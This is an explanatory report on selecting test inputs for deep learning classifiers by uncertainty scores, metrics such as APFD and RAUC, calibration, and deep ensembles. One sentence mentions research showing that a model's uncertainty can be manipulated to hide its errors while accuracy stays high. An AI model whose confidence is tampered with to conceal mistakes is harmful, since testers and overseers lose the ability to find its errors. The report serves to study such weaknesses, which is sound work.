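# Selecting test inputs for deep learning models by uncertainty, and metamodels that predict model errors

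## Why testers rank unlabelled inputs, and how a ranking is scored

Uncertainty-based test selection is a way to test trained neural networks when correct answers are expensive to obtain. A tester runs the network on a large collection of unlabelled inputs, ranks them by how uncertain the network's output appears, and sends the top-ranked inputs to people who supply the correct answers. Testers expect the network to be wrong most often where its output is least certain. A more recent variant adds a metamodel, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples to predict errors from several uncertainty scores combined.

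Testers can check a conventional program's output against a written specification, but a neural network such as an image classifier learns its behaviour from examples, so they need a label for each input, which a person normally assigns by hand. Demir (2024) observes in *Enhancing DNN Test Data Selection through Uncertainty-Based and Data Distribution-Aware Approaches* that inputs have become easy to get in most fields, since digital systems collect them every day and testers can generate more. Labels are scarcer, and some take far more work to obtain than others. For example, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) covers language models that detect security vulnerabilities in source code, where checking a single output may require a security analyst.

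Suppose a tester has a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and enough money to label 500 of them. The classifier is the *model under test*, the 10,000 photographs are the *test pool*, and 500 is the *labelling budget*. A *misprediction* is a photograph on which the model's output differs from the correct label. If the model is right on 92% of the pool, a figure the tester does not know, the pool contains 800 mispredictions. A random selection of 500 photographs would include about 40 of them, while a perfect selection would consist entirely of mispredictions. Testers rank the photographs to try to find more mispredictions than random selection would within the same budget.

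The tester has to rank the pool without labels, and usually does so from the model's own output. The last layer of a ten-class network produces ten raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all ten exponentials: p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10)). The model predicts the class with the highest probability. A photograph with 0.97 for "cat" would rank near the bottom of the test queue, while one with 0.41 for "cat" and 0.38 for "dog" would rank near the top, whichever uncertainty formula the tester uses.

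A softmax score is a weaker guide to whether a prediction is correct than the word "probability" suggests. As Demir points out, networks can be wrong with high confidence. A ten-class network also has to assign every input to one of its ten classes, even a photograph of something that belongs to none of them.

### Three aims that call for different selections

*Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveys 90 papers on testing with little labelling. Of these, 46 aim to find mispredictions, but they use 14 different names for that task. Other papers in the survey use similar tools for different goals, and a selection that suits one goal can be useless for another.

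Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) formally define three of these goals in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. M is the model under test, P is the pool, S is the set of selected inputs (as many as the budget allows), and acc is accuracy.

- To find mispredictions, choose the S that minimises acc(M, S).
- To estimate accuracy, choose the S that minimises |acc(M, S) − acc(M, P)|.
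- To choose data for retraining, choose the S that maximises the accuracy of the retrained model on the inputs left in the pool.

The conflict between finding mispredictions and estimating accuracy is visible in the definitions. A set on which the model does as badly as possible can hardly also be a set on which it does about as well as usual. (Hu and colleagues list a further goal, picking the best of several candidate models, but they found only three papers devoted to it.)

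Selecting inputs to find errors can produce a poor estimate of the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 selection methods in 22 classification settings, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. DeepGini, an uncertainty score computed from the class probabilities, found about 59 mispredictions on average, and random selection found about 16. But accuracy estimates from the DeepGini selections were off by about 36 percentage points, compared with about 2 for random selection. The model mispredicted nearly half of the inputs DeepGini selected, so a tester who took that as the error rate of the whole pool would badly underrate the model.

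A method that finds many mispredictions can also select poor inputs for retraining. Distance-based surprise adequacy, which scores how unusual the model's internal activations on an input are compared with those on the training data, found the most mispredictions, about 105 on average. Retraining on the inputs it selected lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while the best method for retraining raised it by 4.37.

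A selection method may be able to compromise between finding failures and estimating accuracy. Asgari and colleagues call these goals "complementary but often conflicting", but in their experiments on code models, the designs borrowed from statistical sampling did not systematically sacrifice one for the other. Plain uncertainty ranking aims only to find mispredictions, so the evidence on it has to be judged by that aim. A tester who has labelled the 500 most uncertain photographs should not report the model's accuracy on them as its general accuracy.

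### Where the pool comes from

The number of mispredictions in a pool depends heavily on where its inputs come from. *In-distribution* inputs come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* inputs come from a different one. Demir's example is a network trained on photographs of real cats and then shown cartoon cats, which have the same label but look different. Blur, changes in brightness and adversarial perturbations (small alterations designed to make the network fail) can have a similar effect. The difference is one of degree, so a slightly darkened photograph may still count as in-distribution. Unless the two kinds of data come from clearly separate datasets, there is no ground truth for which inputs are out-of-distribution.

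Demir recommends testing on in-distribution inputs before adding others, because an error on a photograph similar to the training photographs points to a weakness in the model or in how its developers trained it. An error on an unfamiliar kind of photograph may only show a gap in the training data.

Anyone comparing selection methods has a second reason to care, because changing the pool can greatly change the error rate. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, correctly classified 98.68% of the 10,000 images in the original test set, but 50.06% of a pool of the same size in which half the images carried adversarial perturbations. Several common measures of a ranking shift with the error rate, so the same score can mean quite different things in the two pools.

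### Scoring a selection at a fixed budget

Most of the measures below require the correct label of every input in the pool. Testers in practice do not have these labels, so researchers use labelled benchmark datasets, rank the inputs without the labels, and then use the labels to score the ranking.

In the ten-class example, the 500 top-ranked photographs might include 300 of the 800 mispredictions. Demir uses *fault detection ratio* to mean the share of all mispredictions in the pool that the selection includes, which here is 300/800, or 0.375. Hu and colleagues use the same term for the share of selected inputs that are mispredictions, which here is 300/500, or 0.6. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses. From here on, this report uses Demir's.

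Both versions have a weakness when mispredictions outnumber the labelling budget. With 800 mispredictions and 500 labels, the share of all mispredictions found cannot exceed 0.625, even with a perfect ranking. The share of selected inputs that are mispredictions can still reach 1, but Hu and colleagues advise against using it in this case because several methods may all reach 1, and the measure then cannot distinguish between them.

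*Test relative coverage*, or TRC, adjusts the denominator to the budget. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, define it as

TRC = (mispredictions found) / min(budget, mispredictions in the pool).

In the example this is 300 / min(500, 800) = 0.6. A perfect selection scores 1 at every budget, which makes TRC a reasonable default for small budgets. While the budget is smaller than the number of mispredictions, TRC is the share of selected inputs that are errors, which usually falls as the tester moves down the list. Once the budget passes that number, TRC becomes the share of all errors found, which cannot fall as the budget grows. Most of the TRC curves that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues plot therefore dip and then climb to 1, and a lower value at a larger budget does not necessarily mean a worse ranking. TRC can also saturate. In three of their comparisons on CIFAR-100,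 a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their method and its closest rival had identical values at or near 1 when the budget was 1% of the pool.

### Scoring the whole order

A tester may not know the budget in advance, or may want to stop whenever the money runs out. In that case it matters how early the mispredictions come in the ranking as a whole. The most established measure of this is the *average percentage of fault detected*, or APFD, which researchers took over from conventional software testing. For a pool of n inputs with m mispredictions at ranks o_1 to o_m,

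APFD = 1 − (o_1 + … + o_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n).

If a ranking of ten inputs has mispredictions at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the ranks add up to 8 and n × m is 30, so APFD = 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.783. This is close to the best possible score for these inputs. A perfect order would put the mispredictions at ranks 1, 2 and 3, giving an APFD of 1 − 6/30 + 1/20 = 0.85.

The ceiling has a general form. In a perfect order the mispredictions occupy ranks 1 to m, and these ranks add up to m(m + 1)/2. Dividing by n × m gives (m + 1)/(2n), and so

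highest APFD = 1 − (m + 1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1 − m/(2n).

The highest possible score is one minus half the error rate. By the same reasoning, the worst order, with all mispredictions at the end, scores m/(2n), and a random order scores 0.5 on average whatever the error rate. The consequences for the two LeNet-5 pools are as follows.

| | Original digits | Half adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.68% | 50.06% |
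| Mispredictions among 10,000 | 132 | 4,994 |
| APFD of a perfect order | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| APFD of a random order | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| RAUC of a perfect order | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RAUC of a random order | 0.503 | 0.666 |

An APFD of 0.75 is a perfect score in the half-adversarial pool but about halfway between random and perfect in the original pool. APFD values from pools with different error rates therefore cannot be compared directly, and their average over several datasets is hard to interpret.

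The last two rows of the table show the *ratio of area under curve*, or RAUC, whose maximum is 1 however many inputs are mispredicted. The curve plots the number of mispredictions found against the number of inputs labelled, and RAUC is the area under it divided by the area under the curve of a perfect order. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) introduced such a ratio as a slight modification of APFD. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) writes it as the sum of the running counts of mispredictions divided by n × m + (m − m²)/2, for n inputs and m mispredictions. In the ten-input example, the running counts are 1, 2, 2, 2 and then 3 six times, which add up to 25. A perfect order gives 1, 2 and then 3 eight times, which add up to 27, so RAUC is 25/27, or 0.926.

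RAUC over the whole pool equals (APFD + 1/(2n)) divided by (highest possible APFD + 1/(2n)). In a large pool, this is practically APFD divided by its highest possible value. The two measures therefore always put competing methods in the same order within a single pool, and RAUC is useful only for comparing results between pools.

This correction is only partial. A perfect order always has a RAUC of 1, but a random order scores 0.503 on LeNet-5's original digits and 0.666 on its half-adversarial pool. A RAUC of 0.7 is therefore well above random on the original digits but only slightly above it on the half-adversarial pool. Normalised APFD, which Hu and colleagues also list, sets the worst possible order to 0 and the best to 1 by subtracting the worst possible score and dividing by the difference between the best and worst. The ten-input example then gives (0.783 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) =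 0.905. This is also the proportion of pairs, each made up of one misprediction and one correct prediction, in which the misprediction ranks higher (19 of 21 here). That proportion is known in machine learning as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC-ROC, and was the most common measure in the survey by Hu and colleagues.

APFD and whole-pool RAUC depend on the order of all 10,000 photographs, but a tester with 500 labels can label only the first 500. Moving a misprediction from rank 9,000 to rank 6,000 improves both scores without changing what the tester finds. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues rejected APFD partly for this reason. They also warn against computing it on the selected inputs alone, since different selections contain different numbers of mispredictions. For example, a method that selects ten inputs and finds one misprediction, at rank 1, has an APFD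 of 1 − 1/10 + 1/20 = 0.95 on those ten. Another method that finds three, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, scores only 0.783 even though it found more.

RAUC can still compare methods when the ranking is cut off at a labelling budget, because the area for the perfect order is then the same for every method. Demir computes it for the first 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 inputs as well as for the whole pool. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) still uses APFD to compare a new ranking method with 22 others, and treats selection as a separate question. Separating the two seems sensible, since a method can order a whole pool well and still waste the first few hundred labels.

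In the names of these measures, "fault" means a single misprediction, although many mispredictions may share one underlying cause. In the running example, a TRC of 0.6 means that the tester has found 300 misclassified photographs, but it does not measure how many separate weaknesses caused them.

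## Uncertainty scores from a single model's output: what theory predicts

The way to rank a test pool that takes the least compute is to run the model under test once on each input and turn its class probabilities into a single number. Testers mostly use one of four formulas to do this. For a model with C classes, let p_1, …, p_C be the class probabilities, p_max the highest and p_second the second highest.

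- Least confidence = 1 − p_max
- Margin = p_max − p_second
- Entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_C log p_C)
- DeepGini = 1 − (p_1² + … + p_C²)

A high value means high uncertainty for every score except margin, which is low when uncertainty is high. Testers therefore sort inputs from the smallest margin to the largest, or subtract the margin from 1, as Weiss and Tonella (2022) do in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*.

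As Demir notes, least confidence uses only the highest probability in the output, margin uses the two highest, and entropy uses all of them. DeepGini also uses all of them. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same least confidence but different margin, entropy and DeepGini scores.

All four scores require class probabilities. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, which ranked inputs by entropy in 2019, calls this an obvious limitation. For example, a network that outputs a steering angle has no softmax layer to provide these probabilities.

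### How DeepGini follows from set impurity

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced the fourth formula in *DeepGini*. They start from set impurity, a measure of how mixed a collection is, and treat the model's output as a bag of items. If the model gives an image 0.94 for "monkey", 0.03 for "dog", 0.02 for "cat" and 0.01 for "tiger", then 94% of the items in the bag are monkeys, 3% are dogs, and so on.

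Suppose someone draws an item from the bag, puts it back and draws again. Both draws are of class i with probability p_i × p_i, so they match with probability p_1² + … + p_C². DeepGini is the probability that they differ, which is one minus this sum. It is 0.5 for a bag split evenly between two classes, 0.18 for a 90/10 split and 0.115 for the monkey image. Feng and colleagues reason that a purer bag has fewer competing classes to confuse the classification, so the prediction is more likely to be correct.

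That last step is an intuition, and DeepGini is not quite the model's chance of error even if the class probabilities are exactly right. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the same quantity as the probability of misclassifying an input if its label were picked at random from the model's output distribution. A real classifier always outputs the top class, so if the probabilities are right, its chance of error is 1 − p_max, which is the least confidence score.

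The two scores are still closely tied. The sum of squares is at most p_max, because each p_i² is at most p_max × p_i and the p_i add up to 1. It is also at least p_max². DeepGini therefore lies between 1 − p_max and 1 − p_max², and the upper limit is never more than twice 1 − p_max:

least confidence ≤ DeepGini ≤ 2 × least confidence.

DeepGini and least confidence can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' least-confidence scores are within a factor of two of each other.

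Feng and colleagues supported their DeepGini formula by proving that it has a single maximum, which occurs when all classes are equally likely. (Maximising the score subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 gives −2p_i + λ = 0 for every class, so all the p_i must be equal.) They acknowledged that entropy has the same property and is almost equivalent, but preferred DeepGini because it is simpler and needs no logarithms. Weiss and Tonella later pointed out that least confidence has the property too. The highest of C probabilities cannot be below 1/C, and it equals 1/C only if all the others do as well. The property is therefore no reason to prefer DeepGini to entropy or least confidence. Of the four scores, only margin lacks it, because margin takes its most uncertain value, 0, whenever the top two classes tie, as in (0.5, 0.5, 0).

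### Where the four scores disagree

A three-class model might output A = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for one input and B = (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) for another. The entropies here use natural logarithms.

| Score | A | B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.52 | B |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.22 | A |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 1.053 | B |
| DeepGini | 0.510 | 0.634 | B |

In A, two classes are almost tied and the third is nearly excluded. In B, one class has a clear lead but less than half of the probability. If the probabilities are right, the prediction is wrong 50% of the time for outputs like A and 52% for outputs like B, so the input closest to a decision boundary is not necessarily the one most likely to be wrong. The usual argument for margin, which Weiss and Tonella repeat, is that an input with a small margin is close to a boundary, where a slight change to the input might change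 the predicted class.

Least confidence can rank inputs differently from entropy and DeepGini. If B is changed to (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), its least confidence falls to 0.45 and A ranks higher on that score. B's entropy is then 1.000 and its DeepGini is 0.596, so B still ranks first on both.

Entropy and DeepGini can also disagree, mainly when there are many classes, because entropy gives more weight to small probabilities. For example, a ten-class model might output 0.7 and 0.3 for two classes on one photograph. On another, it might output 0.8 for one class and spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other nine. The first photograph has the higher DeepGini (0.420 against 0.356), and the second has the higher entropy (0.940 against 0.611). Ranking by entropy would put the second photograph first for labelling, although, if the probabilities are right, it has a 20% chance of being mispredicted,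 compared with 30% for the first.

### With two classes, all four give the same order

None of these disagreements can occur in a two-class model. Let p be the higher probability, so that p is at least 0.5 and the other probability is 1 − p. Each score then depends on p alone:

- Least confidence is 1 − p, which falls as p rises.
- Margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which rises as p rises.
- DeepGini is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p). Its derivative is 2 − 4p, which is negative for p above 0.5, so the score falls as p rises.
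- Entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative is log((1 − p)/p), which is also negative for p above 0.5, so the score falls as p rises.

Since a low margin counts as high uncertainty, all four scores rank the inputs from the lowest p to the highest. In terms of the margin d, least confidence is (1 − d)/2 and DeepGini is (1 − d²)/2. Entropy is approximately log 2 − d²/2, according to *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026), and this approximation is most accurate when d is small.

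Weiss and Tonella's experiments fit the proof, since all four scores had the same APFD (73.52%) on film reviews that a model classified as positive or negative. A tester with a two-class model can use whichever of the four scores is easiest to compute, and an experiment on a two-class task cannot show that one is better than another.

### The case for ranking by least confidence

The theoretical case for uncertainty ranking depends on calibration. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level t, a proportion t of the predictions made with confidence t are correct. Among photographs with a top probability of 0.7, 70% of such a model's predictions would be right and 30% wrong. Least confidence, which is 0.3 for these photographs, then equals the probability of a misprediction.

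The expected number of mispredictions in a set of inputs is the sum of their individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. If a tester's selection includes a photograph with a least confidence of 0.4 and leaves out one with 0.6, swapping them raises the expected number of mispredictions by 0.2. The tester can repeat such swaps until no photograph outside the selection has a higher score than one inside it. The selection then consists of the highest-ranked inputs, and no other selection of that size has a higher expected number of mispredictions, given only the inputs' top probabilities.

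In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, a calibrated model with 92% accuracy would have an average least confidence of about 0.08. If the 500 highest-ranked photographs averaged 0.55, the tester could expect about 275 mispredictions among them, compared with 40 in a random selection. The TRC would be about 0.55. Even with perfect calibration, the ranking can fall well short of a perfect selection because many of the uncertain predictions are correct.

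A stronger kind of calibration would settle the choice between the four formulas. Suppose that the whole output is right, so that among all inputs with the output (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), the three classes really are correct 48%, 26% and 26% of the time. Least confidence is then the best ranking that anyone can compute from the class probabilities, and the other three scores can at most equal it. They can do better only if the probabilities are wrong in some way that happens to favour them. (The differences that Weiss and Tonella measured were small, at most about 1.3 percentage points of APFD.)

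Granese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of statistical tests. They evaluate a detector of untrustworthy predictions by adding the share of correct predictions it flags to the share of mispredictions it misses. The detector with the lowest possible total flags every input whose true error probability exceeds a threshold. Since the true error probability is unknown, they propose two substitutes computed from the softmax output. One ranks inputs in the same order as least confidence, and the other in the same order as DeepGini.

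They also derive limits on how far the true error probability can be from what the model's output suggests. With G for the sum of the squared class probabilities,

1 − √G − Δ ≤ true error probability ≤ 1 − G + Δ.

The term Δ is 2√(2K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, Δ is 0, and output B's error probability of 0.52 lies between the limits of 0.395 and 0.634.

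But the limits quickly become useless as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. If the true probabilities of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the model gives 0.9 and 0.1, K is about 0.154 and Δ is about 1.11. The limits then allow any error probability from 0 to 1. The result gives a reason to try DeepGini on a well-calibrated model, but no guarantee that it will work on an overconfident one.

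Calibration alone is not enough for a useful ranking either. A model that is right on 92% of photographs and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.92 is perfectly calibrated, but every photograph gets the same least-confidence score, so ranking by it is no better than random selection. For the ranking to help, the scores must also vary between inputs in line with their actual chance of error.

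### Harmless and harmful overconfidence

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can be badly overconfident and still rank its inputs correctly. Suppose the true chances of a correct prediction on three photographs are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, and the model's confidence in them is 0.90, 0.97 and 0.999. A tester who added up the least confidence scores would expect 0.13 mispredictions, but the true expected number is 0.65. The photographs are still in the right order, so the tester would label the same ones first.

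Rabanser and Papernot make this point about selective classification, in which a model withholds its prediction when its confidence is too low. The inputs it withholds on are the ones a tester would send to be labelled, so both selections use the same ranking. A correction that raises or lowers confidence without changing the order does not change either selection. Corrections that round scores into a few bins can make selection worse, because inputs in the same bin become tied and the choice between them is random.

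The most common correction, temperature scaling, does not fit neatly into either group. It divides the model's logits by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that this never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. It can change the order of the inputs when there are more than two classes, but not when there are only two, because the top probability then depends only on the difference between the two logits.

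*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example. One image has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The second image ranks as more uncertain by least confidence because its top probability is lower. A temperature of 0.3 changes the top probabilities to 0.594 and 0.771, which reverses the order. A low temperature shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones, so the second image's three 0.20 classes lose most of their probability, while the first image's 0.40 class keeps nearly all of its. Lowering the temperature therefore makes least confidence behave more like margin.

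The gains from such reordering appear limited. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but left the quality of selective classification there largely unchanged.

Overconfidence does harm when it puts inputs in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot call the resulting loss *ranking error*. It is the gap between the model's accuracy on the inputs it keeps and the accuracy it would have on the same number of inputs chosen by the model's true chance of being correct on each. In test selection, the kept inputs are the ones the tester leaves unlabelled. If a tester labels 500 of 10,000 photographs and the ranking error on the other 9,500 is 0.01, the selection has missed about 95 mispredictions that the best possible ranking would be expected to find.

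The worst case is a misprediction made with high confidence, such as a photograph of a dog that the model classifies as a cat with a probability of 0.99. All four scores put this photograph near the end of the queue, so a tester with a small budget will never have it labelled. In a ten-class model, a top probability of 0.99 means that least confidence is 0.01, margin is at least 0.98, DeepGini is below 0.02 out of a possible 0.9, and entropy is at most 0.078 out of a possible 2.303.

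A calibrated model also makes some confident errors. If 7,000 of the 10,000 photographs have a top probability of 0.99, the model will mispredict about 70 of them, and the top probability can't distinguish these from the other 6,930. An overconfident model may make many more such errors, particularly on out-of-distribution inputs. Rabanser and Papernot found that the ranking on such inputs moved further from the ideal as the shift grew. Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide its errors while its accuracy remains high.

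Reducing ranking error requires information that the top probability does not contain. Rabanser and Papernot suggest combining several networks, or training a component that predicts correctness from the network's internal activations. They also describe a test of whether the ranking can be improved. If a second model can predict the first model's errors better than the first model's confidence does, the confidence scores rank some inputs in the wrong order. If no second model can, the ranking is already close to the best available.

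### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A model can be uncertain about a photograph for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that even a perfect model could not tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. Demir gives the example of a camera with poor resolution or a dirty lens, and points out that more training data from the same camera would not remove the uncertainty because it would have the same problems. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model, because its design is unsuitable or its training data did not cover the case. A sharp photograph of a hairless cat may be easy for a person to recognize but hard for a network trained only on cats with fur. Adding hairless cats to the training data would reduce this uncertainty.

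Both kinds can cause mispredictions, so a tester who only wants to find as many as possible has no reason to prefer one to the other. The difference matters when developers act on the results, because they may learn little about the model from errors on photographs too blurred to recognize, and labelers may disagree on the right answer for them.

No formula applied to a single output can reliably distinguish an ambiguous input from one unlike the training data. Suppose a tester runs many networks that fit the training data equally well on two photographs, one blurred and one of a hairless cat. Every network gives the blurred photograph 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", because about half of the similar photographs in the training data showed cats. The training data contain no hairless cats, so the networks differ on the other photograph: some give 0.95 for "cat", some give 0.95 for "dog",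 and some happen to give 0.5 for each. If the model under test is in the last group, it produces the same output for both photographs. Least confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini are all calculated from that output alone, so they give both photographs the same score, as would any other such formula.

If the model under test is instead one of the networks that give 0.95 for "dog", it misclassifies the hairless cat with high confidence. The image's least-confidence score is only 0.05, so it ranks far below the blurred photograph. The disagreement between the networks is the evidence that the prediction is unreliable, but a tester who runs only one of them cannot observe it.

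## Disagreement between several trained models

A tester can observe such disagreement by training several networks and running all of them on the pool. The usual choice is a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks of the same design trained on the same data from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty. Their procedure has four steps:

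- Choose the number of networks, M. They recommend five.
- Give the weights of each network different random starting values.
- Train each network separately on the whole training set, taking the examples in a different random order.
- Run all M networks on a new input and average their class probabilities.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on its own random sample of the training data. A sample drawn with replacement, the same size as the original set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse, and that giving each member random initial weights and a random ordering of the training data was enough.

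### Why different random starts lead to different errors

Training makes many small changes to a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how badly its outputs fit the training labels. Many quite different settings of the weights have a low loss, and the starting values strongly affect which of them training reaches. These settings can give different predictions on images outside the training set.

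Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured these differences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on two harder image datasets. They compared networks by the share of images they classified differently. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed much more, although they were about equally accurate. They also traced paths through the space of possible weights from one trained network to another. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along these paths while the predictions changed, so two networks can have the same accuracy and get different images wrong.

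Different initial weights and different orderings of the training data both increased disagreement between the trained networks, and the initial weights had the larger effect. When Fort and colleagues kept both the same, repeated training runs on one type of chip produced identical networks.

The errors of separately trained networks are different, but they are not independent. If two ten-class networks were each right on 90% of images and made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 19% of images. Only the first would be right on 9%, only the second on another 9%, and on just under 1% both would be wrong in different ways. The networks that Fort and colleagues trained disagreed less than this kind of calculation allows. Ensemble members therefore share some errors, and comparing their predictions cannot reveal an error that all of them make. (A later section describes a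 genomics ensemble that missed errors.)

### Monte Carlo dropout and Flipout

An ensemble of five models needs five full training runs. Two common substitutes get several outputs from one trained network by adding randomness to its computation.

The first, *Monte Carlo dropout*, builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network to prevent overfitting. The tester keeps switching off random units after training, so repeated runs on the same photograph give somewhat different class probabilities. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Ma, Papadakis and colleagues ranked test images this way, with 50 runs per image. They had to take some care in choosing the share of units to switch off, because a high share damages the network's accuracy and a low one produces too little variation.

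Ma and colleagues computed several scores from the 50 outputs. Their *variance score* is the variance of each class's probability over the runs, averaged over the classes. Another score uses only the predicted classes. If H_i is the share of runs that predict class i, out of C classes, the score is the sum of H_i × ln(C × H_i), which equals ln C minus the entropy of the shares. It is low when the predictions are spread over many classes, so inputs with the lowest values are ranked first.

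The extra runs brought little benefit in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, the strength of the correlation with mispredictions was 0.46 for the variance score and 0.44 for the highest class probability from one ordinary run. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the single run did better, with 0.49 against 0.43 for the variance score.

The second substitute is *variational inference*, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. Training adjusts these distributions to fit the data, with a penalty for moving far from a distribution chosen in advance. The tester then draws new weights for each run.

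*Flipout*, which Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name, makes this kind of training more efficient. Networks learn from batches of examples, and drawing separate weights for each example would be very expensive. But if the whole batch shares one draw, the random errors in the training signal are correlated between examples and do not average out. Flipout draws one shared set of random deviations from the mean weights and then flips some of their signs for each example:

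deviations for example n = shared deviations ∘ (r_n s_nᵀ).

Here r_n and s_n are vectors of random +1s and −1s, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The method requires deviations that are independent and symmetric around zero, so flipping their signs does not change their distribution. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, but Flipout needs only 200 random signs per example. A training step takes about twice as much computation as one with a single shared draw.

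Flipout can be difficult to apply to larger networks. Demir used it in every convolutional and fully connected layer of the small LeNet networks. In deeper image classifiers, replacing every layer with a Flipout layer led to very low accuracy or prevented training from converging. For one of them, ResNet-32, Demir got the best results by replacing only the last convolutional layer in each block.

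Both substitutes also produce less varied predictions than a deep ensemble, because they sample networks close to a single solution. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, ran them on photographs of house numbers, and measured how far the outputs of five networks diverged. The divergence was 0.384 for five separately trained networks and 0.034 for five drawn from independent normal distributions around one solution. This sampling is similar to variational inference, although they fitted the distributions to the last steps of ordinary training. In other comparisons, dropout also gave a worse combination of accuracy and variety than separate training.

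### Three ways to turn several outputs into a score

A tester with several outputs for each photograph still needs one number to rank by. There are three main ways to get it:

- *Entropy of the average*: average the members' class probabilities, then take the entropy of the result.
- *Average entropy*: take the entropy of each member's output, then average the entropies.
- *Disagreement*: measure how far the outputs differ, or count how many members predict a different class.

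The first two sound almost the same but can give opposite results. The table shows this for two members and two classes, using natural logarithms.

| Outputs of the two members (cat, dog) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
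| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

In the first row, one member is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog". The average of their outputs is (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible entropy for two classes. But each output has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is also 0. A tester who ranked by average entropy would put this photograph last, even though at least one of the two members must be wrong.

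The difference in the last column is the *mutual information* between the predicted class and the choice of member. Suppose someone picks a member at random and then draws a class from its output. The mutual information is how much knowing the member reduces the uncertainty about the class. With p_m for the output of member m and p̄ for the average output,

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) × [H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)] = (1/M) × [KL(p_1, p̄) + … + KL(p_M, p̄)].

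H is entropy, and KL(p_m, p̄) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_m from the average. The second form shows that mutual information is never negative and is 0 only when all members give the same output. (Fort and colleagues' divergence is the same sum without the division by M.)

Mutual information can distinguish the two photographs from the end of the previous section. The blurred photograph, for which every network gives each class a probability of 0.5, matches the third row of the table and has a mutual information of 0. The photograph of the hairless cat, for which networks confidently predict different classes, matches the second row and has a mutual information of 0.495. Researchers therefore commonly use average entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

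The entropy of the average is usually the safer choice for finding as many mispredictions as possible because it includes both kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information alone would rank the blurred photograph last, even though the prediction has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection to ranking by the variance of the members' outputs in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*. They also acknowledge that a score based on the average can hide disagreement between members.

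Tan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using the average. For two-class models, they derive an upper limit on the probability of ranking two inputs in the wrong order, and the limit is lower for a score based on the average than for one based on the variance. Their experiments on diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes agreed with this.

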